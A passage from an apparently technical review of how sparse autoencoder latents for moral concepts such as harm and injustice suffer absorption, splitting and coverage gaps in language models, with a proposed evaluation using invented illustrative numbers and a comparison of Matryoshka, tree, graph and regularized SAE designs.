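A latent can also seem moral because of how the researcher words the prompts. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 dictionaries trained on seven language models for latents that separate moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most of the neutral ones in "is typically" or a similar phrase. Each dictionary had between 37 and 222 latents that separated the two kinds of prompt.

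They then swapped the endings. The table shows the average activity of the 91 latents from one dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Subject of the prompt | Ending in "morally" | Neutral ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The last word affected the latents' activity far more than the subject did. Liga and colleagues repeated the test on new phrases that five people had rated, and found the same pattern in all 14 dictionaries. With "is morally" at the end, the latents were at least 70% as active on phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain" as on moral ones. Without a moral word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level.

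Latents like these would miss most of the moral cases in ordinary text. Those misses could look like severe absorption, even though the latents never represented moral content.

The dictionaries also reconstructed moral differences badly. Each of the new phrases came in a better and a worse version, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. If $d$ is the difference between the model's activations on the two versions and $\hat{d}$ is the difference between the SAE's reconstructions, the share of the difference that the SAE captures is

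$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert d - \hat{d} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert d \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that reconstructs both versions identically scores 0. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 dictionaries averaged below zero, which is worse than showing no difference. Without it, the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.49.

The language models themselves could distinguish moral matters from others. On prompts ending in "is a matter of", every model's choice of standard (morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence) matched the annotators' 81% to 92% of the time. The dictionaries may therefore have lost something that the models represent. But $d$ also contains everything else that changes when "comforting" becomes "mocking", so the moral part could be small and well preserved. Only a probe on the reconstructions could show whether the dictionaries lost it.

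A different search was for latents that separate moral phrases from phrases about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. It found a few that respond to abstract ideas such as injustice, but most of the others responded to particular words, such as "stealing" and "torture", or to grammar and punctuation. When the prompt contained no moral word, removing latents of this sort weakened the models' moral preferences by 5% to 10% in four of the ten dictionaries tested, and affected the other preferences less. So some dictionaries contain latents that matter for moral judgment, but the study did not compare dictionary sizes.

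### The closest existing measurements

No published study seems to have used labelled cases to measure the absorption of a moral concept in dictionaries of several sizes. Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2 come closest in method. They covered ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members, and three dictionary widths. With 120 active latents per token, average absorption was 46.4% in the best ordinary SAE and 23.9% in their multidimensional design. But it is much clearer whether something belongs to one of these families than whether it is unjust.

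Other work uses moral labels but does not compare autoencoders of different sizes. Liga and colleagues cite a study by Li, Teng and Wang that identifies moral latents by how well their activity correlates with the labels in a moral corpus. Correlation has an advantage over picking the nearest decoder directions because missed cases lower a latent's score, but it does not show which other latents fire in those cases.

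Some misses also occur without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes SAEs with a low L0 in which the main latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. A test for a moral concept has to distinguish these misses from absorption.

### A test for injustice

A researcher who wants to know whether the general injustice latents in a dictionary miss some kinds of injustice could adapt Chanin and colleagues' spelling test. The results in this example are invented.

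1. Collect 1,000 short accounts of injustice, 125 for each of eight kinds, such as wrongful conviction, unpaid wages and racial discrimination in housing. Pair each with a similar account that involves no injustice. Collect a separate set in the same way for training.
2. Train a linear probe on the model's activations for the training set. On the test set, it recognizes 900 of the 1,000 unjust accounts.
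3. Use the training set to choose the general latents, accepting only those that fire on at least five of the eight kinds. In the test set, one or more of them fire on 620 of the 900 accounts.
4. For each of the other 280, remove the active latents one at a time, and measure how much less likely the model becomes to answer that the account is unjust. Then remove them in groups.

In 120 of the 280 accounts, one latent has a much larger effect than any other, and its decoder direction has a clear component along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is therefore 120/900, or 13.3%. In another 90, removing several latents together has a large effect, but no single latent dominates. In the remaining 70, no relevant latent fires.

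The general latents have a recall of 69% on the accounts that the probe recognizes, and absorption by a single latent explains fewer than half of the misses. If the 90 shared cases also count as absorption, the absorption rate rises to 23.3%, so the researcher should choose a definition of absorption before seeing the results.

The 70 unexplained accounts could reveal a coverage gap. If 60 of them concern unpaid wages, the dictionary probably has no latent for that subject. Probes on the reconstruction and the error can then show whether the SAE has lost the distinction. If the 70 accounts are spread evenly over the eight kinds, unreliable latents are a more likely explanation.

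The paired accounts test precision. Latents that fired on half of them would be responding to topics such as courts, wages or housing, so their recall would be weak evidence that they track the moral concept.

The researcher can then repeat steps 3 and 4 with SAEs of other widths, keeping the layer, training text, design and L0 the same. The probe doesn't depend on the SAE, so the researcher can follow each of the same 900 accounts across SAEs. The table gives one possible outcome, again with invented numbers.

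| Latents | General latents fire | One specific latent dominates | Several share | No relevant latent | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 700 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 5.6% |
| 131,000 | 620 | 120 | 90 | 70 | 13.3% |
| 1 million | 520 | 220 | 110 | 50 | 24.4% |

In this outcome, the larger dictionaries have relevant latents for more of the accounts (850 instead of 810), but the general latents fire on fewer (520 instead of 700). A monitor that used only the general latents would get worse as the dictionary grew, while one that also used all the specific latents would improve. If injustice had split completely, no latent in the largest dictionary would fire on five of the eight kinds, so step 3 would find no general latents.

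With 900 accounts, the margin of error on a rate of 13.3% is about 2.2 percentage points, small enough to tell these three dictionaries apart. For one kind of injustice, with about 112 recognized accounts, the margin is about 6 points. These margins reflect only the sampling of accounts, not the differences between training runs.

### Disputed labels

Step 1 assumes that people agree on what is unjust. In the study by Liga and colleagues, the five annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version of a phrase was better (0.977, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), but less on which standard applied (0.738). People may likewise agree that a landlord behaved badly but disagree about whether the behavior was unjust or only rude. The study's phrases were also short and deliberately clear, and people would probably agree less about real disputes over pay or punishment.

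A few doubtful labels can change the result considerably. Suppose 50 of the 120 absorbed accounts describe high but lawful taxes, which the researcher labels as unjust but the language model does not represent as unjust. The probe has learned to flag these accounts by their subject, a tax latent dominates, and the general latents correctly do not fire. Removing these accounts lowers the absorption rate from 13.3% (120/900) to 8.2% (70/850).

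One remedy is to keep only accounts on which at least four of five annotators agree, as Liga and colleagues did with their phrases. But this removes the borderline cases, where a latent could do badly even if it does well on the clear ones. Reporting results separately for agreed and disputed accounts would be better.

Some disputes may concern more than one concept. Recent versions of Moral Foundations Theory divide fairness into equality and proportionality. If two workers receive the same bonus although one did twice the work, the payment is equal but not proportional. A language model might represent the two ideas separately, with no single feature for injustice. In that case, two latents that each fire on half of the accounts would be correct, but the requirement in step 3 could wrongly exclude both.

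### Killing is not always wrong

Killing is often wrong, but most people make exceptions for self-defence, and some for war or euthanasia. In the toy models, this kind of loose nesting weakened absorption.

A simple calculation suggests which latents are the most likely to absorb injustice. Suppose a proportion $q$ of the texts on which a specific latent fires involve injustice, always at strength 1, and the general latent stays off on all of them. The specific latent adds a fixed amount $\delta$ of the injustice direction each time it fires at its usual strength. The average squared error along that direction is

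$$q(1-\delta)^2 + (1-q)\delta^2$$

This error is smallest when $\delta = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. If 95% of the texts about unpaid wages involve injustice, the error is 0.0475, so leaving the general latent off adds little error. If half the texts about killing involve injustice, the error is 0.25, about five times as large, so switching on the general latent for the unjust killings is more worthwhile.

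Comparing absorption rates across kinds of injustice could test this prediction. A second check could be whether the probe scores accounts of self-defence as more unjust in the SAE's reconstruction than in the original activation. It should do so if a killing latent includes some of the injustice direction, because the latent adds that direction to those accounts too.

### Judgments spread over many tokens

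Both studies of moral latents read the model's activations at the last token. This works for a phrase or a one-sentence vignette, but in a longer account the last token may have little to do with the injustice. Ending each account with "This was unjust" would allow activations to be read at the same words every time, but it would also activate latents for the word "unjust", just as the word "morally" did.

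It is safer to read the latents on the account itself and place the question about injustice after it. The model processes text from left to right, so the question cannot affect the activations on the account. The researcher can count a latent as active if it fires on any token of the account, and in step 4 remove it from all the account's tokens at once.

Longer texts also give latents more chances to fire by accident. A latent that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will fire at least once in about 10% of 100-token accounts. With five such latents, at least one will fire in about 39% of accounts. These accidental firings would exaggerate the recall of the general latents, so the paired accounts need to be the same length, and the researcher may have to count a latent as active only above a threshold greater than zero.

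Latents can also be counted as absorbing by chance. The spelling test required a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with the probe. About one random direction in nine would reach that threshold in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The threshold was acceptable for a single word with a few dozen active latents, but an account of 100 tokens could activate thousands, and hundreds of them might pass by chance. A test on injustice would therefore need a stricter threshold.

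### Probes that learn the subject

A probe trained to distinguish accounts of wrongful conviction from harmless accounts of gardening could succeed just by detecting courtrooms. Latents specific to courts and prisons would then point along the probe's direction, and the test would give a false positive for absorption because of the shared subject. The social-norm vignettes in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* are a better comparison than gardening, but they also differ from the moral vignettes in subject.

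Closely matched pairs reduce this problem. For example, a landlord might turn away a tenant because she is black in one account, and because he has already let the flat in the other. Liga and colleagues built 23 such pairs, changing only who is at risk. In one pair, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while driving off without fastening your own is a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on their other phrases picked out the moral version in 90% of these pairs, so it had learned more than the topic. Language models, not people, had checked the labels for these pairs.

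The probe could also respond to any bad event, whether or not anyone acted unjustly. Liga and colleagues found that the direction separating acceptable from unacceptable conduct was similar for moral and non-moral standards, with a cosine similarity between 0.72 and 0.94. The comparison accounts should therefore include bad events without injustice. For example, an account of an earthquake destroying a family's house could be compared with one of a council demolishing a family's house without warning.

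As with harmful intent, a further check is to train the probe on seven kinds of injustice and test it on the eighth. If the probe fails, the model may have no general feature for injustice, and the specific latents would have nothing to absorb.

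## Training experiments meant to prevent splitting, absorption and gaps

If a dictionary's harm latent misses financial exploitation, a user can monitor the more specific latents as well or train a different SAE. Some researchers have changed the training objective so that general latents still fire on cases that specific latents would otherwise absorb. Others have changed the training text so that rare concepts get latents. They tested these changes mostly on first-letter features, sometimes on toxic text or biased job classifiers, and never on a broad moral concept.

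### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE that contains smaller SAEs, like a set of Russian nesting dolls. Its 65,536 latents have a fixed order. For each activation, it makes one reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents, another from the first 6,144, and three more from the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the whole dictionary. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, the loss is the sum of the five squared errors:

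$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. An early latent contributes to all five reconstructions, while a late one contributes only to the last.

The harm and torture example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose a small dictionary has only the harm latent, and a larger one around it adds the torture latent. If the torture latent absorbs harm, the larger dictionary still reconstructs torture cases perfectly, but the small one has no active latent on them. Its squared error on a torture case rises from 1 to 2, because it now misses the harm direction as well as the torture direction. Torture occurs on 5% of inputs, so absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss. With an L1 penalty on both reconstructions, absorption would reduce the penalty by about 0.079λ, so it would lower the total loss only if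 λ were above about 0.63, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so at any positive λ.

This protection depends on where the latents are in the order. Two latents in the same group always contribute to the same reconstructions, so nothing in the nested loss stops one from absorbing the other. A latent for harm probably fires often enough to end up in the first group. But a latent for financial exploitation might be in the same later group as one for thefts from pensioners, and stop firing on those thefts. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the group sizes at random for each batch, which would separate most pairs some of the time. This performed about the same as fixed groups, or slightly worse.

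For example, in an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, trained on a small model of children's stories, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue as well as a latent for female names that still fired on both.

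The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares the Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary SAE of the same size, both with an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train than ordinary ones. Their reconstructions had larger errors, but at higher L0 the language model predicted text about as well from them as from the ordinary reconstructions. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly, but made the model's predictions much worse and the latents much harder to interpret.

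There is no sign that nesting also fills coverage gaps. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on models trained only on board games, where researchers can list the features of a position. Matryoshka latents matched these features about as well as latents from other designs at low L0, and slightly worse at high L0. In their test closest to a moral concept, they checked whether removing gender latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession.

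### The cost of small inner dictionaries

The innermost dictionary is a narrow SAE, so its latents tend to mix in parts of correlated features, which is called hedging. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka training as reducing absorption but increasing hedging. The two problems change a general latent's encoder in opposite ways. For example, absorption subtracts the torture direction from the harm latent's encoder, while hedging adds some of it. With the right weight on the inner reconstruction, these effects could cancel out.

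They tested this in a toy model with one parent feature and three children. Giving the inner reconstruction a quarter of the weight of the full one produced a nearly perfect SAE. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five nested levels on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger level. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level about a third of the full weight, produced better scores for splitting and for probing with few latents than either equal weights or an ordinary SAE, and absorption remained low. Higher fractions scored better on one test of removing unwanted correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every feature.

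The weights partly determine which mistakes a harm monitor makes. If the inner levels have too little weight, more specific latents can fire in place of the harm latent, and the monitor can miss those cases. Too much weight could cause false alarms through hedging, which first-letter absorption scores would not reveal.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another L0. A general harm latent in one Matryoshka SAE might therefore activate on somewhat different inputs than its counterpart in another.

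### How the designs score on SAEBench

Bussmann and colleagues took their scores from SAEBench. Its eight tests cover four things: whether latents match known concepts, whether people can understand them, how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions, and whether changing one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected. The absorption test is part of the first. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the tests into one score because users need different things from an SAE.

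At an L0 between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption, but its advantage often disappeared above 200. Good reconstruction did not reliably indicate low absorption in other designs either. For example, SAEs with a penalty called p-annealing absorbed less than gated SAEs but preserved the language model's predictions less well.

One SAEBench test finds latents that fire more often on texts about hazardous biology than on encyclopedia articles, forces them to negative values, and checks whether the model gets worse at questions on that subject while keeping its other knowledge. This test is not among the five that the Matryoshka design won. It also cannot show whether a latent misses cases, because changing a few latents can alter the model's answers even when many others carry the same concept.

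Chanin left the absorption score out of the SAEBench audit because it measures one specific failure rather than general quality. But three later studies by other research groups, which tested trees, graphs and a new penalty, also found that Matryoshka SAEs absorb much less than ordinary ones, so the result seems reliable for first letters.

### One parent for each latent

A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents before specific ones but does not record which specific latent belongs under which general one. *Tree SAE* adds these links during training. It arranges the latents in two or four layers and gives each latent at most one parent, from an earlier layer. A child can fire only when its parent does. The loss adds up the errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training occasionally moves dead latents to parents that fire often or whose texts the SAE reconstructs badly.

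On GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents, the tree design had about as little absorption and splitting as a Matryoshka SAE. It reconstructed activations better but left many more latents dead. None of the experiments involved harm or morality.

Requiring a parent latent to fire prevents its own children from absorbing it completely, but any activity above zero meets the requirement. A latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was the apparent parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", even though it fired only weakly on the party names and the two concepts have no obvious connection. A harm latent could also meet the requirement by firing very weakly on fraud, and a monitor with a higher threshold would miss those cases.

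Allowing each latent only one parent is a more serious problem for moral concepts. A carer who empties a pensioner's account both harms and cheats the pensioner, but a tree has to put the financial exploitation latent under just one parent, such as harm or unfairness. If it goes under unfairness, and the unfairness latent fires on only 80% of financial exploitation cases, the exploitation latent's recall can't exceed 80%, even if the harm latent fires on every case. Every other latent below unfairness would also miss the cases that the unfairness latent misses.

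### Several parents, or none

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, let a latent have any number of parents. Their method, the adaptive graph SAE, alternates between finding links and retraining the dictionary. A set of latents qualifies as a latent's parents if it passes four checks:

1. All the parents are active on most of the texts where the child is active.
2. Together, their contributions to the reconstruction resemble the child's.
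3. The child reduces the reconstruction error beyond what the parents can do alone.
4. The set explains the child better than smaller or alternative sets.

Retraining then moves shared content back to the parents. For example, if the torture latent's decoder direction is the sum of a harm direction and a torture direction, the method moves the harm part back to the harm latent. The reconstruction stays the same, but the harm latent is now active on torture. The method also adds new latents where the SAE repeatedly makes the same error on texts that activate a child and all its parents.

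In a dictionary of 30,720 latents for Gemma 2 2B, about 24% of the latents with parents had more than one parent. A latent for "appellant" had three parents, which were latents for appeal courts, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. All three were active on 91% of the tokens where the appellant latent was active. A latent for financial exploitation could similarly have latents for harm and unfairness as parents.

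The table compares four designs on the same layer. The last column gives the share of sampled links that held up on new text, involved a child that added something of its own, and were rated sensible by a language model judge. The researchers added links to the ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs after training.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Absorption | Links passing all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
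| Ordinary | 50.0 | 66.8% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka | 50.0 | 68.0% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Tree | 40.8 | 66.3% | 5.1% | 18.8% |
| Adaptive graph | 50.1 | 67.0% | 9.2% | 69.6% |

The tree design has the least absorption. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to its lower L0, but in SAEBench a lower L0 usually meant more absorption, so the tree's advantage may be real. The adaptive graph leads in the last column partly because the first two checks resemble the rules it uses to choose links. The judge, whose verdicts are better evidence, accepted 75% of the graph's links with several parents, compared with 58% of those added to the ordinary SAE.

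Moving shared content also reduced absorption on its own. A single round on an already trained SAE cut the absorption rate from 42% to 28% and barely changed the reconstruction. However, the method may not correct complete absorption. If the harm latent never fires when the torture latent does, it fails the first check and doesn't count as a parent. Shen and colleagues tested individual concepts only with first letters, so nobody knows whether the method would link financial exploitation to both harm and unfairness.

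### A penalty on similar latents

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces cross-sample consistency regularization, which penalizes latents that look redundant. The method doesn't assume a hierarchy, so it doesn't depend on finding the right links, as trees and graphs do. It assumes only that two latents with similar decoder directions probably share a concept.

To compute the penalty, the method squares each latent's activity on every input in a batch, adds up the squares and takes the square root. This gives the latent's batch length. The method adds this to the batch length of the latent with the most similar decoder direction, then multiplies the sum by the square of the cosine similarity between the two directions. Pairs with directions at right angles therefore add nothing to the penalty.

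Suppose that in a batch of 100 inputs, 20 contain harm alone and 5 contain both harm and torture. If all decoder directions have length 1, a torture latent that has absorbed harm needs an activity of √2 to supply both directions.

| Arrangement | Sum of activities | Sum of batch lengths | Squared similarity | Penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorption | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

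The ordinary L1 penalty depends on the sum of activities and favours absorption, while the new penalty favours separate latents. The similarity factor is essential because, without it, the sum of batch lengths would be lowest, at 7.07, when the harm latent kept only two thirds of its activity on torture cases. Jin and colleagues prove that this sum discourages absorption only once absorption has reached a certain level, which it had in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined.

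With 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced absorption and splitting without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs still had less of both, but their reconstructions were less accurate. The penalty also reduced absorption in SAEs for two models with about 8 billion parameters. The evaluation used SAEBench and covered no moral concept beyond the gender and profession test.

The assumption behind the penalty is doubtful for harm. A language model might represent physical and emotional harm with two separate features that point in similar directions. The penalty would treat accurate latents for these features as redundant and push them apart or merge them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features of this kind.

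### Choosing text for rare kinds of harm

A better objective helps little when a kind of harm is too rare for an SAE to learn a latent for it. Changing the training text may help more, since an SAE trained on chats did better in the refusal tests than one trained on web text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) took this approach to train specialized SAEs. They started from a few examples of a subject, searched a large collection for related text, and continued training a general SAE on what they found. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of training text.

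Searching for texts by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when the SAE later had to handle physics in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original examples improved results on similar text but worsened them on the new format. A keyword search for financial exploitation might return texts that contain "fraud" and "victim" but miss the carer's story, which contains neither word.

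Muhamed and colleagues repeated the experiment with toxic text. This is the closest any of these training methods comes to a test on harm. Searching by meaning again worked better than searching by keyword, and the specialized SAE's latents were linked to more of the rare tokens in toxic text, which suggests better coverage of unusual words. But the researchers didn't check whether each kind of abuse had a latent, or whether a general toxicity latent still fired on all of them.

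They also tested specialized SAEs on biased job classification. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. Removing gender latents should make it rely on information about the profession instead. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, such as male nurses, rose to 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with one specialized using five biographies. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the latents, with accuracy reaching 89.0% for the general SAE and 89.5% for the specialized one. The researchers used balanced, labelled data to choose which latents to remove, so the experiment shows that the specialized SAE had better latents for this task, but not that someone could find them without such labels.

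Even specialized training favours common cases. To counter this, Muhamed and colleagues tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the inputs with the largest losses:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on input $i$, $N$ is the number of inputs and $t$ sets the tilt. If 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.04, but the tilted loss at $t = 10$ is about 4.5, so reducing the loss on the one badly reconstructed input matters most. Tilted training covered more rare tokens and produced latents that fired more broadly, but it gave less precise control over individual concepts. Broader latents may be less prone to splitting, but the researchers did not measure absorption.

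O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs from scratch on about 195,000 examination questions and answers, 94% of them from one collection of medical entrance exams. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance on medical text than general SAEs did. Many of their latents had clinical meanings, such as glandular fever or loss of taste, whereas a sample from a general SAE included latents for "often", "get", "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues argue that training on a narrow subject also reduces splitting and absorption, but they give no scores for either. They point out that the first-letter test would provide little information about medical concepts.

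### How a narrow corpus could cause more splitting

There is reason to expect training on more relevant text to increase splitting instead. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the threshold for a dictionary with a million alive latents is roughly 1,000 mentions per billion tokens. Suppose financial exploitation appears 100 times per billion tokens in general text, and thefts by carers 20 times. Both would be unlikely to get a latent. In a corpus where both are 100 times as common, both probably would. This would fill the gap, but the latent for thefts by carers could then absorb cases from the one for financial exploitation.

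An SAE might also fail to learn a general harm latent if nearly every text in the corpus is about harm. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on two independent features. The feature without a latent was present on 20% of inputs, and the constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction came to include it at a strength of 0.2. If harm were present on almost all inputs, the constant could supply most of the harm direction, and a general harm latent would improve reconstruction very little. Mixing in ordinary text and harmless accounts of similar subjects should reduce this risk, though no experiment has tested this on harm.

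### Which designs suit harm

Harm belongs to several hierarchies at once. Financial exploitation is a kind of harm, unfairness and crime, and torture may also belong with war or imprisonment. A single-parent tree fits this structure worst, despite its low absorption score, because it forces a choice between these categories and prevents child features from firing when their parent fails to fire. The adaptive graph fits best in theory, but only one study supports it, and its rule for finding parents may overlook the pairs with the worst absorption.

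The Matryoshka SAE is the better choice for now, partly because it has the most evidence behind it. It also requires general latents to come before specific ones but doesn't assign parents, so latents for harm, unfairness and crime can all stay active when a later latent for financial exploitation fires. Injustice is a harder case than harm because its latent may come late enough to share a group with latents for particular injustices.

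For rare kinds of harm, a researcher could train a Matryoshka SAE on general text mixed with accounts of those harms found by semantic search, and give the inner levels somewhat less weight to limit hedging. Nobody has published a test of this combination. A test would need labelled cases of each kind of harm to measure recall, and harmless stories about police, hospitals and money to check harm latents for hedging.
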